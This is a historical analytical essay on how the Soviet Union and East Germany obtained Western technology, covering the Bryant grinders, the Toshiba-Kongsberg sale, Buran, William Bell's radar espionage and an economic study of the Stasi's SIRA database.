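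By about 1974 the Il'ich factory had six machines ready for a test before a commission from Moscow. Two were Bryants, two were exact copies of Bryants, and two were original Soviet designs, and all six passed. The factory built ten more machines, largely by hand, in 1975 and 1976, and 53 in 1977. A second Leningrad plant began production in 1978, and output rose to 209 that year and 234 in 1979. Soviet specialists said the new machines cleared the backlog of orders in under two years and made further imports unnecessary.

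These accounts come from Soviet newspapers and specialists celebrating a national success, and Gustafson added the caveat "assuming the Soviet accounts have any truth to them". But the production figures are specific, and the accounts sound less like pure propaganda because they include early failures. If they are accurate, the Soviet Union made more grinders in 1979 alone than it had bought from Bryant.

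The purchase probably helped, because it gave engineers at the Il'ich factory working Bryants to study and copy, which were much more useful than drawings. But they might have learned as much from the Swiss machines. Gustafson credited much of the success to political priority, which brought the factory extra money and the cooperation of research institutes that usually worked separately.

### Whether the grinders made Soviet missiles better

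Less than a year after the sale, the Soviet Union began flight tests of missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that the Soviets could not have produced these missiles without the imported machines.

By 1981 the intelligence agencies officially held that the Bryant grinders had arrived too late to be crucial in developing these missiles. Soviet factories already had similar foreign machines, and Bryant's were no longer the best available, since some American firms had switched to Japanese ones. Edwin Speaker, of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in 1976 that the Soviet Union had flown reasonably good gyroscopes in its missiles before the sale.

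This addresses the design of the missiles better than their production. Soviet forces first deployed a multiple-warhead missile in 1974 and, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force. Speaker thought that supplying bearings for just one of the new missiles, the SS-19, would take up the full capacity of a fairly large national industry. Even American manufacturers rejected about nine out of ten sets of bearings as not good enough for missile guidance. More grinders would have given Soviet inspectors more bearings to choose from.

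On the other hand, one guidance system aims all the warheads on a missile, so 500 warheads required far fewer than 500 systems. Missile builders also had first claim on the best Soviet bearings, regardless of who had made the grinding machines. The extra output may therefore have gone mainly to lower-priority customers, and Gustafson suspected that civilian users gained most from foreign machines. The sale may have made missile production easier, but there is little evidence that Soviet missiles would have been much less accurate without it.

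### The propeller machines

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair began in 1980, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Tekmashimport wanted machines that could cut very smooth propellers. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics company Toshiba Corporation held just over half the shares.

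A milling machine's "axes" are the directions in which it can move or tilt the cutting tool or the metal. A large propeller blade curves and twists along its length, so a machine needs to control several axes at once to shape it accurately. COCOM barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independently controlled axes. Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 had nine. It stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

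The parties signed five contracts in 1981. In the first, Tekmashimport ordered four machines through C. Itoh, the large Japanese trading house that normally handled Toshiba Machine's exports. Using the usual broker helped to avoid suspicion. The trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, agreed to supply the computers that would guide the machines. This took two contracts, one for the sale to the Soviet customer and one for delivery to Toshiba Machine, where the computers would be installed. The last two covered the finder's fees that the manufacturers owed Wako Koeki.

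Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for this model. Neither government checked these claims. Japan had 34 inspectors for COCOM rules at the time of the scandal, and Norway had six licensing officials. A Japanese newspaper also reported that a ministry official had written a memo for Toshiba Machine on how to get round the rules.

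Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines they were buying, almost as if the sale had been lawful. Japanese and Norwegian engineers travelled to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install them at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where two were in place by December 1983. Earlier that year Toshiba Machine had agreed to supply four smaller five-axis propeller machines, falsely described in the paperwork as drilling machines. All four were working by late 1984.

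Toshiba Machine knew where its product was going, so the National Academies class the affair as an illegal sale rather than a diversion. Its parent company, Toshiba Corporation, paid a law firm to investigate, and the firm cleared the parent. The firm found that the highest level of Toshiba Machine had approved the orders, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* recounts that the firm's report also described burned records and whistle-blowers whom Toshiba Machine had silenced.

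### Discovery and punishment

Japanese officials said the secret came out through attempted blackmail. In December 1985 the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office threatened to reveal the sales unless someone paid him. When nobody did, he allegedly wrote to COCOM. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues, which by one account included quieter Soviet submarines. Both accounts may be true, but the Japanese one is more specific, and the Pentagon had an obvious interest in taking credit. The public learned of the affair from a Detroit newspaper on 27 April 1987.

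Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, which King's College London estimates cost the company more than $100 million in business. C. Itoh could not sell machine tools to the bloc for three months, and Wako Koeki received a reprimand. Police arrested two employees of Toshiba Machine. Its president resigned, as did the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.

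The US Senate wanted to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group for up to five years. Japan's trade minister made an emergency trip to Washington to argue against the ban and found the atmosphere "extremely severe", the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. In 1988 Congress passed a law barring companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years.

### How much quieter the machines made Soviet submarines

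A propeller makes noise mainly through cavitation, the sharp pressure changes its blades cause in the water, and through the regular beat of the blades cutting through the hull's wake. American forces listened for these sounds over great distances. One acoustics expert said that a single watt of propeller noise in the Strait of Gibraltar could be heard off Virginia.

The Soviet navy learned how detectable its submarines were partly from John Walker, an American sailor who spied for the KGB for nearly two decades until his arrest in 1985. He handed over thousands of classified documents and the keys to coded naval messages. Wrubel, drawing on 1987 press reports, writes that Walker's material showed Moscow how accurately the Americans could track its submarines by propeller noise, and that this prompted Soviet buyers to look for better machine tools.

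Estimates of the damage were enormous and inconsistent. One Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its advantage. Senator Jesse Helms said the distance at which NATO could hear a Soviet submarine had shrunk from 200 miles to ten. King's College London found allegations ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be a reliable measure of the damage.

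These estimates credit the machines with improvements that had other causes too. In 1987 the newest Soviet attack submarines, the Mike, Sierra and Akula classes, were reportedly 100 times quieter than older ones, and Wrubel lists them among advances the Soviet Union had made on its own. Submarines take years to design and build, so Soviet designers must have settled the main features of these classes before the end of 1983, when the Leningrad yard had only two of Toshiba's machines in place. The yard could have fitted better propellers later, but propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise.

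American officials first thought that Soviet yards used the nine-axis machines to make submarine propellers. They later thought that the yards used the five-axis machines for submarines and the larger nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If the later view is right, the 1981 sale of nine-axis machines, which drew most of the outrage, did less for Soviet submarines than the smaller sale of five-axis machines that followed.

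The machines were also not the first of their kind in Soviet hands. Toshiba's report said that the Soviet Union already had French propeller machinery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The head of the French company replied that he knew of no irregular sale, and that any such sale must have involved equipment its predecessors delivered in the 1970s. Toshiba wanted to minimise its own guilt, but Norwegian police found similar sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Many ended up in military plants, including ones that made submarine propellers.

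Toshiba's machines probably helped Soviet yards make good propellers faster and more consistently. They were not the reason Soviet submarines began to get quieter, and nobody has separated their contribution from that of other factors.

### An open purchase and a covert one

Soviet buyers acquired the grinders openly and the propeller machines through fraud. Western restrictions did not create the demand for either. Soviet industry wanted precision bearings when the United States refused to sell the grinders, and still wanted them after Washington agreed to the sale and after Leningrad began making its own grinders. The Soviet navy wanted quieter propellers because the Americans could hear its submarines.

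The two restrictions differed in how many countries they covered. Only the United States had refused to sell the grinders, so the Soviets could buy them legally in Switzerland. COCOM's rule on multi-axis machines covered Japan and most of Western Europe, which left few lawful suppliers.

The Kama truck plant offers a closer comparison. In 1972 the United States licensed three computer-guided milling machines for the plant, although they were on COCOM's embargo list. The licence allowed the Soviet Union to buy them openly, much as it had bought the grinders. They were less specialised than the propeller machines and went to a declared civilian customer, but they belonged to the same broad family.

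Soviet buyers did not always have to hide their purchases, because COCOM members sometimes ignored its rules. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused because the Soviet aircraft industry could use them, then relented because France was already supplying such presses. COCOM still rejected the sale, because France had never admitted to its own exports.

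In the Toshiba case, the Soviet Union apparently paid close to the normal price for machines that no COCOM country could lawfully sell it under the embargo. The four nine-axis machines cost $17.4 million, or about $4.35 million each, and Wrubel values the same model at $4 million to $5 million.

The Soviets also received the kind of help that Bucy's panel had considered most dangerous. Kongsberg provided software for designing propellers, and the contracts promised five years of service. A spy who stole the plans of an MBP-110 could not have supplied either. Norway cut off Kongsberg's support when the scandal broke in 1987, more than three years after the first machines reached Leningrad.

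## The space shuttle and fighter radar: open documents and secret ones

Soviet aerospace designers mostly wanted documents, both public and secret. NASA, the American civilian space agency, published much of what it learned about building the space shuttle, a reusable spacecraft that took off on rockets and landed like an aeroplane. The US government classified the radars that its newest fighters used to find targets and aim weapons. Soviet collectors pursued both the shuttle and the radars, which suggests that secrecy was not what attracted them.

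### What NASA published

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, NASA reports and NASA-funded contractor studies were the Soviet Union's most important source of unclassified aerospace material from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. They covered almost every part of the shuttle, including its airframe, materials, flight computers and engines. Some contained computer programs for analysing the design. Soviet officials also named the University of Kansas, MIT, Ohio State and Penn State as sources on electrohydraulic controls, which the Soviet Union could use in aircraft, helicopters and its own shuttle.

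Anyone could get many of these reports from the National Technical Information Service (NTIS), a branch of the US Commerce Department that indexed government-funded research and supplied copies to users at home and abroad. Its database held more than 80,000 documents related to space, including more than 10,000 from NASA or NASA-sponsored work. In *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984), a top-secret assessment since partly declassified, the CIA called NASA documents and contractor studies the largest Soviet source of American space technology. The agency could not cite a specific NASA paper that the Soviets had obtained through NTIS, but assumed they had taken what they needed.

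Intelligence officers did most of this collecting. The CIA estimated that well over half of what the Soviet intelligence services acquired on aerospace was unclassified, as was a high share of Soviet acquisitions generally. Shuttle reports were the largest group of unclassified NASA documents they collected. A public document that met a VPK requirement presumably helped an officer's record as much as a stolen one, and was much safer to get.

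Some shuttle documents were harder to obtain. The VPK budgeted more than 50,000 rubles for papers on the orbiter's control system, which suggests that it did not expect them all to be publicly available. Soviet spies also targeted three NASA research centres and Rocketdyne, the company that built the shuttle's main engines. Even so, The Space Review's *Theft, the sincerest form of flattery* concludes that the information apparently came from commercial databases. Popular accounts such as *The Forgotten Soviet Space Shuttle Could Fly Itself* (Handwerk, 2016) therefore give the wrong impression when they describe the Soviet shuttle as the product of "stolen plans".

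One of NASA's most valuable releases, in June 1982, was the surface heating data from the shuttle's second and third flights. A spacecraft becomes extremely hot as it returns from orbit, and its designers need to know which parts get hottest so they can protect them without adding unnecessary weight. NASA estimated that the data could save the Soviet Union the equivalent of $750 million in research and development, as well as considerable time.

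That estimate is probably higher than what the Soviets actually saved. It is about a third of the total savings Soviet ministries claimed for 1976–80, which were 1.4 billion rubles, or about $2.2 billion at the rate American officials used for research costs. NASA was estimating what the data could be worth, and may have meant the cost of obtaining them independently. But the data were certainly useful, because Soviet engineers could not measure the heating on a full-size orbiter of their own until they flew one in 1988.

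### Why the Soviet Union wanted a shuttle

By 1971 the Soviet Union had extensive data on the American shuttle, but the Central Institute of Aviation Engine Building, which dealt with the subject for the aviation ministry, showed little interest. President Nixon approved the shuttle programme in early 1972. In 1973 the institute was translating hundreds of English-language documents about the shuttle, many of them detailed technical papers full of charts.

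This is a useful test because Soviet interest changed while access apparently did not. The institute could have translated the documents it already had in 1971, but it started to take them seriously after the United States had committed to building the spacecraft. A change in restrictions is therefore not needed to explain the new interest.

The CIA inferred from the translations and from construction at Soviet factories that Moscow decided in 1973–74 to copy the American orbiter with some modifications. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* cites a decree of 17 February 1976 in which the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers formally approved the Soviet shuttle, later named Buran. The design was not yet final, but the decree already required the spacecraft to carry 30 tons into orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the American shuttle's capacity. The CIA's earlier date probably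 marks the start of serious work on the American material.

The decree's first aim was to counter the "likely adversary's" military use of space, and the Soviet Defence Ministry was to set the technical requirements. It was public knowledge that the Pentagon would be an important customer for the American shuttle. Soviet specialists also doubted NASA's claim that the shuttle would make launches cheaper. TsNIIMash, the leading Soviet space research institute, concluded that the promised savings were a cover story for a military programme.

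Two Soviet mathematicians, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, went further and argued that a shuttle could take off from California, dive into the atmosphere after a single orbit, drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow and climb out again before returning to base. Veterans of the Soviet programme later credited this study with the decision to build Buran. But the first version was printed nine days after the decree, and Mstislav Keldysh, the head of their institute, did not sign the report until 24 March. Emil Popov, a VPK official who attended many of the meetings that led to the decision, also denied that the study had influenced it. At most, it strengthened the leaders' belief that they had made the right choice.

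Suspicion of American secrecy therefore contributed to Soviet demand for a shuttle. Soviet officials could read in detail how NASA was building the spacecraft, but they did not believe what NASA said it was for, and more engineering data would not have reassured them. They wanted the same capability because they feared what the United States might do with it, and they used the published data because it helped them build their own shuttle.

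### How much of Buran was a copy

William Casey, the director of the CIA, called the Soviet shuttle "a virtual copy of ours", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984). His agency described the Soviet orbiter as virtually identical to the American one in appearance and size, but noted a major difference in the placement of the engines.

The American shuttle carried its three main engines in the orbiter's tail. Soviet designers put theirs on the central booster rocket and gave the orbiter only small engines for manoeuvring, as the CIA had reported in an earlier estimate. They also chose liquid-fuel boosters, whereas the American shuttle used solid fuel. Removing the heavy engines changed how the orbiter flew and meant that the Soviet rocket, Energiya, could serve as a powerful launcher for other cargo.

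This combination made engineering sense. Keeping close to the American shape let Soviet designers use more of the American findings on airflow and heating. They had less reason to copy the American propulsion system, because their industry had long experience with liquid-fuel rockets, although it lagged in engines that burned liquid hydrogen. In 1984 the CIA thought the Soviets already had most of the technology they needed. It expected further data from American flights to save them time and reduce their risks, particularly in aerodynamics, heat protection and computing.

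American intelligence first saw a Buran prototype in February 1983, mounted on top of a modified Bison bomber at a Soviet test centre. Buran made its only spaceflight on 15 November 1988. According to Fighter Sweep, it orbited twice without a crew in about three and a half hours and landed automatically, roughly ten feet from its target.

The Soviet Union may have saved years of work on Buran without gaining much from it. The Space Review calls the shuttle a "white elephant" that was too expensive to operate and had no effective mission, and suggests that the American data helped the United States by encouraging its rival to build the shuttle. The Soviet leadership might have built one anyway, at even greater cost. Even so, saving money on development did not necessarily increase Soviet power.

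### William Bell and the fighter radars

A fighter's radar has trouble finding a bomber flying far below it, close to the ground, because the ground reflects far more of the signal than the bomber does. A "look-down/shoot-down" system distinguishes the moving bomber from the ground and guides a missile towards the bomber. American fighters had such systems in the 1970s, and the details were secret.

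William Bell, a radar engineer who had worked for Hughes Aircraft in California since 1952, was in financial trouble after a divorce. Around the start of 1978 he met Marian Zacharski, a neighbour in his apartment complex who represented a Polish machinery company and secretly worked for Polish intelligence. They became friends and tennis partners. When Bell mentioned his money problems, Zacharski offered to pay him for documents.

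Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (1981) describes how Zacharski drew Bell in. Bell first received $5,000 for some unclassified documents. After a second payment, of $7,000, he realised that he had compromised himself and would have to supply secrets. The two payments came to $12,000, the deposit he needed for an apartment. The unclassified papers gave Zacharski a hold over Bell, even though they may have been worth little to Poland.

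Zacharski supplied a film camera that could take single frames, and the Poles told Bell which documents they wanted. Bell photographed secret papers and delivered much of the film in Europe, including on two trips to Austria in 1980 and one to Switzerland in April 1981. By his own account, he received about $110,000, mostly in $100 bills and gold coins.

The FBI had suspected Zacharski almost from his arrival in 1977, and knew by early 1979 that Polish agents were getting classified radar documents from Hughes. It did not identify Bell for another two years. On 23 June 1981 three agents questioned him at the company's headquarters and then at a hotel. According to CrimeReads, one agent told Bell that a Polish diplomat who had defected in New York had provided information. Bell confessed and agreed to wear a recording device to a meeting with Zacharski, after which the FBI arrested both men.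 The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Bell pleaded guilty to espionage and received an eight-year sentence and a $10,000 fine.

The press report *Convicted Spy Gave Polish Agent Details of Stealth, B1 Bombers and F15* summarised a CIA account of the damage Bell had done. He had passed on details of the F-15's look-down/shoot-down system and of the "quiet" radar for the B-1 and stealth bombers, which was meant to be hard to detect. He had also compromised the Phoenix air-to-air missile, the Patriot and Hawk air-defence missiles, a submarine sonar, and radars for tanks and ships. The Los Angeles Times also listed the F-14's radar. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that his material saved the Soviet Union several tens of millions of rubles and advanced its technology by about five years.

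### What Soviet designers took from the F-18

Soviet officials gave their most detailed account of savings for documents on another American fighter, the F-18. They estimated that the documents had saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development and 35 million rubles. The Office of the Secretary of Defense put the equivalent cost of American research at $55 million and thought the documents had probably saved more than a thousand man-years of labour. It considered this one of the Soviets' most successful uses of Western technology.

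The F-18 papers provided the technical basis for new look-down/shoot-down radars on the latest Soviet fighters. Soviet engineers adopted American methods for designing components, mapping terrain and sharpening the radar image in real time. They also adopted the use of fast Fourier transforms, which quickly break a signal into its component frequencies. An object moving towards or away from a radar changes the frequency of the echo, so a computer that separates the frequencies can distinguish an aircraft from the ground behind it.

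Documents on the F-18 and F-14 also prompted two long-term research projects to design a radar-guided air-to-air missile from scratch. Soviet engineers used the documents to write specifications for equipment that would interfere with the two fighters' radars. Soviet industry would therefore have had good reason to want them even if it had no need to copy the radar.

It is not clear who supplied the F-18 papers. Hughes made the radars for the F-14, F-15 and F-18, so Bell is an obvious candidate. But the F-18 is not on the published lists of what he passed on, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense credited both the KGB and the GRU with obtaining documents on the three radars. The five years attributed to Bell and the five years attributed to the F-18 papers may be the same saving, so adding them together could count it twice.

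The radar case is weaker evidence than the shuttle of what attracted Soviet collectors, because the radars were both secret and militarily important throughout, and either quality could explain the interest. But the techniques that Soviet designers adopted point to a practical need. In 1984 the CIA judged the two countries essentially equal in radar technology overall, with the Soviet Union ahead in some components. The United States led in digital radar, which depends on fast signal processing, and digital techniques were a large part of what Soviet designers took from the F-18.

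The KGB collected open material from a conference of the Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society, a professional body for engineers, and Soviet specialists used it to improve a radar for detecting low-altitude targets. The US National Technical Information Service (NTIS) held unclassified documents on the design and testing of the F-15, but the details of the aircraft's radar were secret, and the Soviets relied on spies for information missing from the public material.

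### Whether spies or open sources mattered more

In assessing Soviet acquisition of space technology, the CIA concluded that an item obtained through espionage probably had a more direct and significant effect on Soviet military programmes than an item from another source. But it also concluded that espionage had yielded only a modest amount of classified and proprietary technology, and that other channels had contributed more to the Soviet space effort as a whole because they supplied so much more.

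Both conclusions are plausible. The F-18 papers probably saved the Soviets about ten times as much research as the most useful scientific conferences combined. But those papers covered a single radar, and the Soviets used thousands of openly acquired technical documents directly in their space research.

Stolen material was more valuable on average partly because of how the Soviets chose their targets. They generally tried lawful channels first and had little reason to risk an agent for something of minor value. They therefore stole the material they most wanted and could not get elsewhere, so its higher value does not show that they wanted it because it was secret.

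The Soviets also copied several other space systems that the United States had published a good deal about. Information on GPS, the American satellite navigation system, had been public since the 1970s, and the CIA thought it might have helped the Soviets design GLONASS, their equivalent. Soviet data-relay satellites closely resembled an American system and used almost the same frequency bands. In life-support systems for astronauts, where all of NASA's research was unclassified, the two countries were roughly equal. The CIA attributed this partly to Soviet access to the research, but Soviet crews also had extensive experience in space.

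Scientific cooperation was another lawful channel. France and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 75 joint space projects over two decades. Through one of them, the Soviets obtained the components of PIRAMIG, an imaging system they used on the Salyut-7 space station. Soviet aircraft designers ordered plans and drawings of the American C-5 transport and received them within months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Those plans helped them develop a large military cargo aircraft.

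These findings are mainly about space, where much of the technology came from a civilian agency whose policy was to publish its work. The balance between open and secret sources was probably different for missiles or submarines, which may be why the intelligence officials the National Academies panel consulted ranked espionage first for Soviet military power as a whole.

### Five to ten years from acquisition to weapon

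The CIA estimated that a critical technology routinely took five to ten years to appear in a Soviet weapon after collectors obtained it.

Much of the delay came from the way Soviet engineers developed weapons. They chose the technology for a new system at the beginning, preferred components that already worked, and then largely froze the design. The CIA estimated that a complex space system took seven to 12 years to go from approval to its first flight test, with roughly five to seven of those years coming after the freeze. If a useful American document arrived after the freeze, designers normally saved it for the next version. They were also unlikely to start a programme that depended on something collectors had not yet obtained.

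The CIA knew of recent exceptions in which acquired technology had entered service within two or three years. Soviet designers trusted American engineering data enough to use much of it without the extensive testing they required for their own. This saved time but left them open to deception, and Weiss later claimed that American officials had fed them a rejected shuttle design.

The F-18 papers could save five years of research even if the resulting radar took several more years to reach a squadron. But a weapon that entered service in 1985 often reflected what collectors had obtained in the late 1970s, so it is weak evidence of how they responded to controls imposed in the early 1980s.

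The Soviet shuttle, Buran, took longer than the CIA's usual range. It flew about 15 years after the American documents were translated in 1973. A spacecraft with a new rocket takes longer to develop than a radar, and even with the documents, the Soviets still had to build and test it.

### The cost of closing the databases

The CIA considered it impossible to keep published research and other public information from the Soviets. It expected them to make more use of the Freedom of Information Act, the law that allows people to request unpublished government records. The Soviets were also searching databases electronically, which made it quicker to find useful reports among tens of thousands.

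Documents that were harmless individually could be sensitive in combination. The abstracts in government and commercial databases were all unclassified, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense warned that some of them, taken together, might reveal American strategic capabilities and weaknesses. An official who checked one document at a time could approve them all without noticing this risk.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense suggested screening material before it entered the databases, and either leaving out sensitive government information or restricting it to American and allied defence contractors. It acknowledged that this could also slow American research. The databases were meant to show engineers what others had already done, so an engineer at a company without a defence contract might have to repeat work that the government had paid for. A Soviet collector might still obtain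 a restricted report through an allied firm.

As a narrower measure, the CIA suggested delaying the release of selected material to foreigners by more than a year. Because Soviet designers froze their plans early, even a delay could matter if it kept a technology out of reach when they had to decide. They would then have to spend more of their own resources, accept a less capable system or postpone the programme. Uncertainty about whether the material would arrive in time could have a similar effect.

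A delay would have worked better for some releases than others. In 1971 the Soviets had extensive shuttle data they were not using, so receiving it a year later would probably have made little difference. They were already building an orbiter when the 1982 heating measurements came out, and withholding them for a few years might have forced the Soviets to do more testing or accept more risk. But American officials would have had to guess which documents mattered to Soviet designers and when, and the CIA admitted that such delays would hurt joint projects with allies.

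Western scientists strongly opposed attempts to restrict their exchanges with Soviet colleagues. The CIA thought these scientists underestimated or ignored the intelligence work of Soviet visitors. It also accepted that knowledge in people's heads and documents was the hardest kind of technology to control, and that a large amount would probably reach the Soviet Union even if governments adopted most of the proposed improvements.

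The agency also predicted that extending export controls to sensitive items not yet controlled would force the Soviets to rely more on industrial espionage. Closing the databases would probably have had a similar effect. Shuttle reports would have become slower and riskier to obtain, and the Soviets would have had to recruit people like Bell to get some of the documents they could previously order.

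## East Germany's records: what the stolen technology was worth

East German records give a better idea of what stolen technology was worth than the savings that Soviet ministries claimed. The country's foreign intelligence service logged incoming technical information in a database that survived the end of communist rule. Economists have compared the entries with the later productivity of the industries that could have used the material.

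The service belonged to the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi. In 1971 it set up a science and technology sector modeled on the KGB's, according to the historian Kristie Macrakis (2009, in *Science and the Stasi*). By the end of 1988 the sector had about 260 full-time staff, roughly a quarter of the American estimate for Directorate T.

The Stasi collected Western technology for Moscow as well as for East Germany, and Moscow relied more on allied services after 1980. In 1985 Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electronics trade official who smuggled technology for the Stasi, was trying to obtain an American laser-guided navigation system that helped aircraft to land. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) describes how a West German businessman bought a plane fitted with the system and flew it to East Germany. Soviet specialists removed the system, and the plane went back to West Germany for resale without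 it.

### The SIRA database

The Stasi's database, SIRA, recorded 189,725 items of scientific and technical information between 1968 and 1989. Each entry gave the date of arrival, the informant's code name and registration number, and keywords describing the contents. The Stasi then passed the material to state companies and research institutes.

The database names 2,968 informants. Half of them delivered about four items or fewer, while "Froebel", who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344 between 1982 and 1989. The sixth most common keyword, used 10,419 times, means "exchange precluded". It may have marked material that the Stasi would not share with allied services. If so, the Stasi was presumably free to share much of the rest.

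In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Glitz and Meyersson used SIRA to measure what the espionage was worth to East German industry. They assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries, which let them match 151,627 items to at least one industry. Computers and electronics accounted for 100,279 of these, followed by chemicals with 33,409.

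They left military and aerospace keywords out of the 16 industries. Their results therefore offer little evidence about weapons, Moscow's main reason for wanting Western technology, and none about how much the Soviet Union gained from its share of the material.

### How the study measured productivity

The study measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. West German industry was far ahead by this measure. The study tested whether the gap narrowed more in industries on which the Stasi had recently received more information.

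Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in a draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, set out the calculation in detail. Leaving aside some optional controls, their main equation is:

$$\Delta \ln\left(\frac{A^W_{j,t+3}}{A^E_{j,t+3}}\right) = \rho\,\frac{S_{jt}}{Y^E_{jt}} + \eta\left(\frac{R^W_{jt}}{Y^W_{jt}}-\frac{R^E_{jt}}{Y^E_{jt}}\right) - \theta \ln\left(\frac{A^W_{jt}}{A^E_{jt}}\right) + \lambda_j + \pi_t + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

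Here *A* is productivity, *W* and *E* are West and East Germany, *j* is an industry and *t* is a year. The left-hand side is the change in the productivity gap over the three years after *t*. *S* is the number of items the Stasi received about that industry in the three years before *t*. Dividing it by *Y*, East German output in millions of euros, adjusts for the industry's size. If espionage narrowed the gap, ρ should be negative.

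The other terms account for other reasons the gap might have changed. *R* is the number of patent applications, which stands in for each country's own research. The θ term accounts for the fact that industries that are far behind tend to catch up anyway. λ covers lasting differences between industries, π covers events that affected all of them in a given year, and ε is what remains unexplained.

In the draft, ρ was −0.049, so one extra item per million euros of output went with a gap about 5 percent smaller three years later. A rise of one standard deviation across industries, or 1.4 items per million euros, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF (2022), an American technology-policy institute, gives 7.3 points for the published version.

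### Whether espionage was the cause

This relationship could arise even if espionage had no effect. The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that East German planners already expected to catch up, and espionage would then get credit for their progress. Espionage could also look less useful than it was, because when West German companies in an industry innovated quickly, the gap would widen and informants would find more to steal.

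Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by isolating changes in the flow of information that the Stasi did not choose. Most informants had specialised training and long careers in particular companies, so their handlers could not easily move them to another industry. One calculation used only informants who were already active in 1970 and assumed they kept covering the same industries. Another used productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs. Both gave larger effects than the original estimate (ρ = −0.066 and −0.121), though the differences were not statistically significant.

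The calculation based on informants who stopped reporting would give too high a figure if West German counterintelligence worked hardest in industries that were about to advance quickly. The Stasi would then have lost informants just as the gap was widening for other reasons. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of this but still preferred the lower original estimate.

They also repeated the analysis with 18 other developed countries in place of East Germany. These countries did not receive the Stasi's information, so it should not have helped them catch up with West Germany, and the data showed no sign that it had. In the draft's separate analysis of the two Germanys, the effect appeared as faster growth in the East, not slower growth in the West.

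These checks make a real effect likely, but they do not show that information alone produced it. Trade officials such as Ronneberger were smuggling in machines and components at the same time, and the industries that received the most documents probably also received much of this equipment. The draft does not control for this, so some of the benefit it attributes to informants may have come from smuggled goods.

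### Fifteen percent more productive, and still far behind

To estimate the total benefit, Glitz and Meyersson calculated how productivity would have developed from the early 1970s if no industry had received stolen information. In the published article, they estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. By that estimate, East German productivity was about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

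West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989, according to the draft, which put East Germany at roughly 35 percent of the West German level. Without espionage, it would have been at about 30 percent. This was a large gain for an intelligence service, but most of the gap remained.

The exact figure should be treated with some caution because it changed a lot between versions. The 2017 draft implied a ratio only about 6 percent lower, and the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, which summarises another early version, says the gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger. The basic relationship between information and productivity hardly changed over the same period, going from 6.9 points to 7.3, so most of the revision must have come from how that relationship was projected over two decades.

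The benefit also came from a small share of the material. From 1980 Stasi evaluators graded many items on a five-point scale and rated 2.8 percent of these "very valuable". These items had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the great bulk, rated "average" or "valuable", had no detectable effect. Low-rated items also appeared to help somewhat, so the grades were an imperfect guide. Soviet evaluators had likewise singled out only a small share of what their collectors brought in.

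Stolen information helped most in industries whose productivity was already fairly close to the West's. The draft divided the observations into four groups by the size of the productivity gap. An extra item of information had about 12 times as much effect in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the largest, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers in the more advanced industries presumably had the skills and equipment to use what they received.

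The Stasi collected more on computers and electronics than on any other industry, yet West Germany's productivity lead in that industry grew from about 4.8 to 1 in 1972 to 5.2 to 1 in 1989. The draft estimated that espionage slowed this growth, and that the lead would have reached 6.6 to 1 without it.

### Embargoed industries or advanced ones

Glitz and Meyersson describe East German espionage as largely a response to the Western embargo. This is plausible, but they did not test it statistically, because they had no measure of how heavily COCOM restricted each industry.

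About two-thirds of the items that the study matched to an industry concerned computers and electronics, roughly the share that these and related fields took up in Britain's edition of the COCOM industrial list. This overlap doesn't by itself show that the embargo drove collection, because electronics was also the fastest-advancing field and East German leaders had decided in the 1970s to become a world power in computing. They would have wanted Western designs even if COCOM had never existed.

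The Stasi also collected a great deal on less obviously military subjects, including cheaper ways to use energy, better methods of processing raw materials, and uses for industrial by-products. "Environmental protection" appears as a keyword more often than "IBM". The American Economic Association's summary shows East German output of polyester fibre and silk rising and falling with the amount of intelligence on them. The embargo is unlikely to explain much of this interest, though the information was not necessarily open, since Western companies had commercial reasons to keep such processes secret.

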